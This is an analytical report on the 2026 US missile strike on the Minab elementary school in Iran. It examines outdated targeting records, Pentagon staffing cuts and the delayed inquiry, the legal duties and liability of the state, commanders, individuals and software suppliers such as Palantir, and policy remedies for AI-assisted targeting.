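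A larger team would have had a better chance of finding the school, but it could not have examined everything. At 30 minutes a target, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours. Ten people could do that in just over six working days, while one person would need about three months. Ten people could also have first checked targets in towns, or old entries for sites next to civilian buildings.

The cuts also affected the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, a separate office that Congress had written into law in 2022. Wes Bryant, who worked there from 2024, told the Associated Press that people in the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date. The office was discussing how to update it, but that work stopped after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. Another former Pentagon official called the strike a natural result of these cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality.

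The staffing cuts probably don't fully explain the strike. The target record and parts of the no-strike list had been wrong for years before the cuts, and the analyst's note went unnoticed under both Trump and Biden. Even a fully staffed office might not have reviewed the Minab site by February 2026. But the cuts removed people whose main task was to ask who might be inside a building, just as the military was preparing to strike far more buildings than usual.

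### The unpublished inquiry

The military normally assesses a strike in three phases. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target, and staff completed them within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen's mid-July report for CNN, said nobody had ordered this third phase by early July. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

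A US official told CNN that the separate inquiry, under a general from outside Central Command, was meant to replace the third phase. That is partly reasonable, because the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own work, but CNN's sources said both reviews could have gone ahead. They also said that Central Command had given only a handful of officers access to the investigators' interviews. This restriction is harder to justify, because other officers still choosing targets in Iran might have been relying on data that was also outdated.

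The general submitted the findings to Central Command in April. The official said the later delay occurred because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the system, so they needed further examination. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported renewed pressure from Congress on July 13. President Trump told Fox News that week that he didn't think there could be "a conclusive report".

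In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to hold the report back until after the midterm elections on November 3. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's story, says the report had been nearly finished for months. On October 13, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth for a publication date by October 26. As of October 23 the Pentagon had not announced one, and there has been no sign of publication since the elections. The Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and describe what had happened after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

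### What would have caught the error

A recent image might have been enough to identify the school, if someone had studied it with an open mind. The December 2025 image showed dozens of people apparently playing in the courtyard. An image taken at night or on a Friday would probably have shown an empty yard, but the painted walls, sports field and separate entrances would still have been visible. However, a reviewer who only wanted to confirm that the building was still standing could have looked at the same image and approved the target.

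Change detection software could have flagged the wall and the entrances, but only if it compared a recent image with one from around the time analysts classified the building as military. Most of the conversion was over by 2017, so comparing images from 2025 and 2026 might have revealed nothing unusual. For old targets, it is more useful to look for changes since somebody last established what the building was for, and a database could store that date and image with each entry.

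According to Albergotti, people normally review targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send any that look odd for computer-vision analysis. It is unclear whether anyone did so for Minab. Under this process, a reviewer has to be suspicious before requesting the analysis that might show a reason for suspicion. Running the analysis automatically on every fixed target with an old entry would avoid this problem, but would also produce many alerts about harmless changes, such as new roofs and parking lots.

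A map cross-check looks like the easiest remedy. Some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps and having a person review any conflicts. Such a check should have easily caught the Minab school, because online maps already labeled it. If software flagged 200 targets in a hypothetical list of 1,000 as close to a school, clinic or mosque, reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take 50 hours, about a day's work for six people.

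Maps have errors, and an enemy could label a missile depot as a school, so a match should lead to a closer look rather than automatically remove the target. The check would also miss new or unmarked schools. But because it uses information from outside the military's databases, it can catch a mistake that appears in every internal record.

Connecting the 2019 tool to MIDB would have addressed the Minab error most directly. Someone responsible for the entry would also have needed to see the note and make a decision, and the target should have stayed off strike lists until then. Otherwise, the note could have become another warning that a hurried commander bypassed.

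Vetting, an optional check by intelligence agencies, is meant to catch this kind of error. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked the agencies to vet this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Three people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that older targets may not have been vetted again because of the campaign's speed and scale.

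Vetting would have caught the error only if the agencies had looked beyond the existing record, for instance at recent images, online maps or the analyst's note. Earlier reviews of the building had left the entry unchanged. In 1999, the CIA similarly used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the strike killed three Chinese citizens.

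## Who is responsible when a strike is a mistake

The law of war forbids attacks on civilians and civilian buildings, but it allows for the incomplete information people have when they approve strikes. Legal disputes about a mistaken strike therefore mostly concern how well people checked the target and what they knew when they attacked it. The rules are the same whether the information came from a satellite image, drone video or an old file.

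### What attackers have to check

The main duties are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined it, but the same core duties are part of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind all states. According to *The Iranian School Strike* (2026), a legal commentary from Opinio Juris, the United States does not dispute that the duty to take precautions is customary law.

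Attackers must distinguish military objectives from everything else. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Just Security's March 2026 analysis of the Minab strike stresses those last words because they rule out relying on a building's past use. A warehouse that held launchers two years ago and now holds furniture is a civilian building. When in doubt about a place that normally serves civilians, such as a school, attackers must presume that it is civilian.

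Article 57 of the protocol requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. If several missiles are on their way to one compound and the first impact reveals a mistake, the duty to cancel or suspend applies to the rest, as long as somebody is watching and can still stop them.

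The rule of proportionality forbids attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, but it is little help when planners misidentify a building. If they think a school is a naval depot, they will expect few civilian deaths, and the strike will look proportionate.

Lawyers disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks the law. According to Just Security, a strike on a civilian building violates the duty of distinction on its face, but the United States considers it lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the building was a military target. If staff checked recent images, maps and intercepted messages, and all of them still pointed to launchers in the furniture warehouse, the strike would be lawful in the US view. If staff checked nothing, it would be unlawful in either view, because failing to verify a target is itself a violation.

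### How much checking is feasible

States generally take "feasible" to mean what is practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. Staff may have two minutes to confirm what a launcher is if it is about to fire, but they usually have days to check a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. Just Security argues that target data must at least be reasonably current, and that a years-old record of a fixed site is hard to defend when ordinary satellite images showed that the site had changed.

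It is less clear whether a military can choose a fast process and then plead lack of time. A targeting cell that has to make 1,000 decisions an hour may be unable to review them any better. But Article 57 also binds the planners who chose the date, the number of targets and the size of the staff weeks earlier, and for them more checking was feasible.

Speed has military value, and the definition of "feasible" allows for that. A sudden attack can destroy missiles before the enemy launches them, and no state has to employ unlimited numbers of analysts. But the most defensible reading is that a faster process excuses a weaker check only when waiting would have caused a real military disadvantage, as it often would with a mobile launcher but rarely with a fixed building.

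Software also makes more checking feasible. If comparing a target with online maps takes a few seconds, a commander can hardly argue that there was no time for it. Lack of time will be a weaker defense for a military that uses AI to find targets faster but not to check them.

### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces and agencies do, even if no individual is proven guilty. In principle, this makes the state the easiest party to hold responsible. One agency's failure to pass a correction to another is a poor excuse, because both belong to the same state.

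A state that strikes a fixed target based on an outdated record has probably broken international law if a current image would have shown the change. Responsibility for a false detection is more open to argument. The strike may have been lawful if the military had tested the model in similar terrain and a trained reviewer with enough time made a reasonable mistake about a moving truck. Skipping a review such as vetting, which is optional under US doctrine, does not automatically break international law, but it does if nobody made an equivalent check.

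A state that breaks these rules owes reparation. It must also investigate credible allegations of serious violations, and according to Just Security, this duty applies even if the government has not admitted responsibility. Enforcement is weak, since no international court can automatically hear such a case against the United States. Even so, in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner in 1988, though it did not admit legal liability.

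### The commander

Commanders are responsible for their own orders and can also be liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, military commanders are liable if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Just Security's analysis uses a test that is harder to prove, under which the commander must have known or consciously disregarded clear information, but the statute sets that test for civilian superiors, such as a defense minister.

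The correct test makes it easier to hold a commander liable, but only if a subordinate committed a crime. If an analyst, a planner and a lawyer each made an honest mistake, there was no crime for the commander to prevent.

A commander who ignores a warning that a record is outdated has a weaker defense if the strike is a mistake. According to Just Security in March, command responsibility for the Minab strike was unlikely unless someone had specifically warned commanders that the building was wrongly classified. CNN reported in July that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated Iranian records, but those warnings were general. Suppose one old entry in 200 wrongly lists a civilian building as military. The chance that any one target is wrongly listed is then 0.5 percent, but the chance that a list of 1,000 includes at least one such building is about 99 percent. A commander could be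 almost certain that the list contained a civilian building without knowing which one.

A prosecutor would emphasize the whole list, while a defense lawyer would focus on the single building. Criminal law usually examines a particular attack, which favors the defense. But accepting the risk is hard to justify if a few days of checking would have removed most of it.

When a false detection leads to a mistaken strike, the commander's responsibility depends largely on what they knew about the model. A commander who knows that its accuracy drops sharply in snow, and still gives reviewers 20 seconds per image, has accepted a risk that a commander relying on good test results has not. A commander who orders staff to skip a review is directly responsible for that decision, whatever the software recommended. Most commanders who make such mistakes are more likely to be reprimanded or removed from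 their post than put on trial.

### The individual under criminal law

Criminal liability depends heavily on what the person was thinking. The table shows how the outcome changes for someone who approves a strike on a school.

| What the person knew | War crime under the Rome Statute | War crime if recklessness is enough | Dereliction of duty under US military law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew it was a school | Yes | Yes | Yes |
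| Knew of a substantial risk and went ahead | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Should have known but did not | No | No | Yes, if the person neglected a known duty |
| Could not reasonably have known | No | No | No |

The Rome Statute makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack at a civilian building, and it generally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. Just Security concludes that a mistake based on an old database entry falls well short of that standard. The International Criminal Court would also have trouble getting jurisdiction over a US strike in Iran. The United States is not a member, so the court would need Iran's consent or a referral from the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The US war crimes statute doesn't cover such a mistake either, since it excludes deaths that are collateral damage or result from a lawful attack.

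Dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the US military code, is a more realistic charge, according to Just Security. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known about it, and willfully or negligently failed to perform it. An officer whose job was to update the Minab entry might fit that description if they ignored the analyst's note, but probably not if they never received it.

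The same test works for the other kinds of error. A reviewer who accepts a false detection after examining the image properly has made a mistake, but one who accepts it without opening the image may have neglected a duty. If a superior ordered the reviewer to skip the image, the focus should shift to the superior's conduct. But Article 92 covers only people in uniform, according to Just Security. It would not apply to a civilian analyst, a company engineer or the defense secretary, though any of them might have contributed more to the mistake than the officer who approved the target.

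### The supplier

A company that sells targeting software does not decide on attacks, so Article 57 does not apply to it in the way it applies to a commander. Its employees could be criminally liable if they knowingly helped someone commit a war crime, but selling a product that later contributes to an accident is very different. The more natural claim would be that the product was defective.

US law makes such claims very difficult. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected military suppliers from liability for design defects if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications and the product met them. The supplier must also have warned the government of any danger that it knew about and the government did not. Suppliers have further protection in wartime. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued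 the government and companies that had helped build the Vincennes's combat system, and a federal appeals court rejected all the claims.

Palantir's position on Minab is that exposing outdated source data was not Maven's job. This is reasonable up to a point, because a software company can't inspect buildings in Iran, and the government supplied the record. But a designer can decide whether an entry last checked ten years ago looks different on the screen from one checked yesterday. If Palantir knew that staff expected Maven to catch contradictions, it should have told them plainly that Maven didn't, though it is not publicly known whether it told them.

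Responsibility for a false detection depends on who built the model and what they disclosed. The NGA has overseen production of many of the computer-vision models, so Palantir would not necessarily be to blame. A supplier that knew its model did badly in cities and said nothing would be more to blame than one that reported the problem to a unit that ignored it. If a unit skipped a review, the supplier would bear little responsibility unless it had encouraged users to think the software made the review unnecessary.

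Contracts are probably a better tool than lawsuits, because the Pentagon would not have to prove a defect in court after people had died. It could require suppliers to report known weaknesses and keep records of errors, and could withhold payment if they didn't.

### How lawyers judged the Minab strike

Legal commentators largely agree that the United States failed to check the Minab school properly. Human Rights Watch (2026) said the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A March commentary in Opinio Juris concluded that the strike almost certainly violated the duty of precaution, and Just Security took much the same view.

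They disagree more about whether it was a war crime. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission of independent experts found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. That is a much lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. In the finding, quoted in *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026), the experts also acknowledged that the United States had neither answered their questions nor fully published its own inquiry.

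The mission concluded that the failure went beyond negligence and that US forces attacked "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to a Reuters report carried by Ynetnews, *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes, Tehran crackdown crimes against humanity* (2026). According to the same report, the mission also said the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without verifying it sufficiently. US officials' accounts of an old entry for a naval building or factory do not mention a commander. If both are true, planners had two pieces of bad information, and one may have made them less inclined to question the other.

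The mission's use of the word "indiscriminate" is hard to square with its own findings. The word usually describes an attack that is not aimed at a specific military target, such as shelling a whole town, but the mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, an Associated Press report published by Gulf News. One could argue that someone who hardly checks whether a building is military is not really aiming at a military target. But that argument stretches the usual meaning of the word and works only if recklessness is enough for the crime. Some international judges have accepted recklessness for unlawful attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute's general rule suggests that it is not enough.

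Even lawyers critical of the war found the mission's case weak. The September commentary at Opinio Juris calls the US and Israeli attack on Iran an act of aggression and expresses no doubt that both countries committed war crimes, but its title calls the mission's analysis "unconvincing". Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, summarizes the finding as a reckless failure to verify the target and argues that the mission could have said more to support it.

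The White House rejected the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. President Trump had said in June that "nobody" intentionally attacked a girls' school. If that is true, it rebuts the charge of intentionally attacking civilians, but not the charge that people failed to check.

The mission's report is not legally binding, though international courts could eventually use its evidence. A firmer judgment depends on facts that the Pentagon still holds, especially who saw the warnings and what they did next. *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argues that this law is not suited to giving the public the quick legal clarity it wants after civilians die. Almost nine months after the strike, Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still examining whether the available evidence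 showed a violation.

### Does AI create a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that using AI can leave nobody who fairly deserves blame. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow made a well-known version of this argument about weapons that choose their own targets. He argues that programmers can't predict everything a learning machine will do, commanders don't control each of its choices, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. So if the machine commits what would otherwise be a war crime, nobody may be properly responsible.

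One answer for Maven is that a person approves each strike and is therefore responsible for it. Just Security takes this view, arguing that militaries cannot delegate the legal responsibility for verification to an algorithm. This is legally correct, because people who use software still have a duty to check, even if using it makes them feel less responsible.

Holding the person who approved a mistaken strike responsible is morally unfair unless that person had enough time, information and authority to decide differently. They may have had 20 seconds, no access to the original image and no real power to refuse. Madeleine Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

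When a reviewer lacks those things, the people who designed the job should answer for more of the result. They chose the threshold, the number of reviewers and the daily target count. These decisions are easier to judge than a reviewer's single click, because the designers had weeks to think and could have asked for test results.

Responsibility is harder to assign when many people each make a small mistake. At Minab, an analyst put a note in the wrong tool, the people responsible for the entry may never have seen it, and staff trusted the database. Each might deserve a little blame without being guilty of a crime. This can happen without any AI, as the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade showed. Software makes the problem worse by adding people whose choices matter, such as those who label training images or design the screen, and by making an old record look like a fresh recommendation.

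Part of the gap is therefore practical, and militaries can close it before a strike by assigning duties to named officers. If one officer must keep a target entry current and another must approve the detection threshold, a court-martial can later examine whether each met that duty.

### Rules for software that only recommends

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

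The Maven Smart System recommends targets, but a person selects them and a separate weapon strikes them, so the directive probably does not cover the platform as a whole. The directive does cover some semi-autonomous weapons that identify possible targets and cue them to an operator, so its requirements for review and testing can apply to a detection model built into such a weapon. Those requirements probably don't apply to the same model on a separate planning platform, even though its mistakes could lead to just as many deaths.

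Some members of Congress want to change this. Brian Hudson's *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* describes a fiscal 2027 defense bill from the House Armed Services Committee. The bill would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that helps with, or significantly affects, target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. That wording would clearly cover Maven, and it would probably cover a model that only sorts satellite images if analysts used its detections to develop targets.

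The rules for buying software also determine what a program has to document before anyone uses it. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) tested those rules on a hypothetical program that combines ordinary images, radar and signals intelligence into targeting recommendations. They rated whether Pentagon guidance gave clear instructions for the planning documents the program would need, and did the same for conventional flight-planning software as a comparison.

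Only testing received the top rating, "explicit", and only when program staff also used separate guidance from the Pentagon's AI office. Human oversight was rated "partial". The guidance covers accountability and intended use in general terms, but Lugo and Davis found no standard criteria or review point at which a program must show that its oversight is adequate. A team could therefore promise that a human will review every target without having to show how many wrongly marked targets the reviewers catch or how long they have to review each target.

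They also found that the guidance does not clearly require a program to link each software release to the exact data, model and settings behind it. Without such records, investigators might be unable to tell whether a flawed model, corrupted data or a software fault caused a mistaken strike.

The study is limited because one person did the rating, the program was hypothetical, and Lugo and Davis examined planning rules rather than what programs do in practice. Maven's managers may have added stronger checks of their own. If so, the quality of oversight depends on who manages each program, and the next program's managers may not add the same checks.

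International rules are looser still. Fewer than half of the countries at a February 2026 summit in Spain on responsible military AI endorsed a non-binding text that affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not. Hudson cites more specific recommendations from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which wants militaries to review operations afterwards and to retest or suspend an AI system when concerns arise about its reliability, safety or compliance with the law.

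### Which remedies would help

Keeping a log is the cheapest remedy. It should include the image, the detection and its score, the model version, any warnings on the screen, and the name of each person who approved the target. Storing twenty 5-megabyte images for each of the 13,000 targets struck in Iran would take about 1.3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A log would not have saved the school in Minab, but it could show whether Maven had only sorted an old list or added a new recommendation. The log should also record who set the target quotas and staffing levels, because otherwise it will mainly document the mistakes of junior reviewers.

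An age limit on target assessments could prevent some errors. It should cover the last time someone judged what a building was for, not just the age of the latest image. There was a photograph of the Minab school from December 2025, so a rule requiring an image less than six months old would have allowed the strike. Commanders also bypassed the warnings they had. A stronger rule would block any fixed target with an old entry until somebody rechecked it or a named officer gave a written reason for going ahead. That officer could not later claim to have been unaware of the risk. But officials may try to avoid receiving such warnings, so it matters that the law can also punish people for what they should have known.

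An independent auditor with access to classified data could measure how often the models are wrong in particular terrain and whether reviewers catch the mistakes. But the problems an auditor finds may go unfixed. In 2020, the GAO pointed out deficiencies in the replacement for the old target database, and staff were still using the old one in 2026. An audit would prevent more mistakes if serious findings automatically restricted what a system could do until somebody fixed the problems.

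Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule" that borrows from software engineering, where teams stop releasing new features after too many failures. Credible evidence of grave civilian harm would trigger a temporary suspension of the system in comparable missions, an independent review and a public explanation. Such a rule would not have prevented the strike on the school, which happened on the first day of the Iran war, but about 12 of every 13 strikes in the campaign came after that day.

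The main objection to suspending the whole platform is that doing so could endanger troops who rely on it for warnings. Suspension might also fail to fix the underlying problem, since staff using older tools would have drawn on the same outdated entries. After Minab, a narrower pause would have made more sense. The military could have stopped striking fixed targets whose records were old, rechecked them, and continued to use the software against launchers that were about to fire.

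Publishing inquiries would help outsiders assign responsibility, and it might also help the United States. The UN mission inferred recklessness without seeing the interviews with the people involved. If those interviews show that nobody in the chain of approval knew of a serious risk, publishing them would be the best answer to the war-crime finding. If they show that someone did know, the public has a stronger claim to know too. Either way, other units could learn during the war which records to distrust.

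Routine checks after strikes may be the most useful remedy, because they don't depend on a disaster that makes the news. They would also address what Larry Lewis described to Newsweek as the greatest risk, that nobody checks the answer afterwards. The military could check a random sample, including strikes that nobody has complained about. If one target in 200 was really a civilian building, a sample of 600 strikes, less than 5 percent of those in Iran, would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such building. The checks would need to record whether software had helped choose each target, which the military's current assessments do not do.
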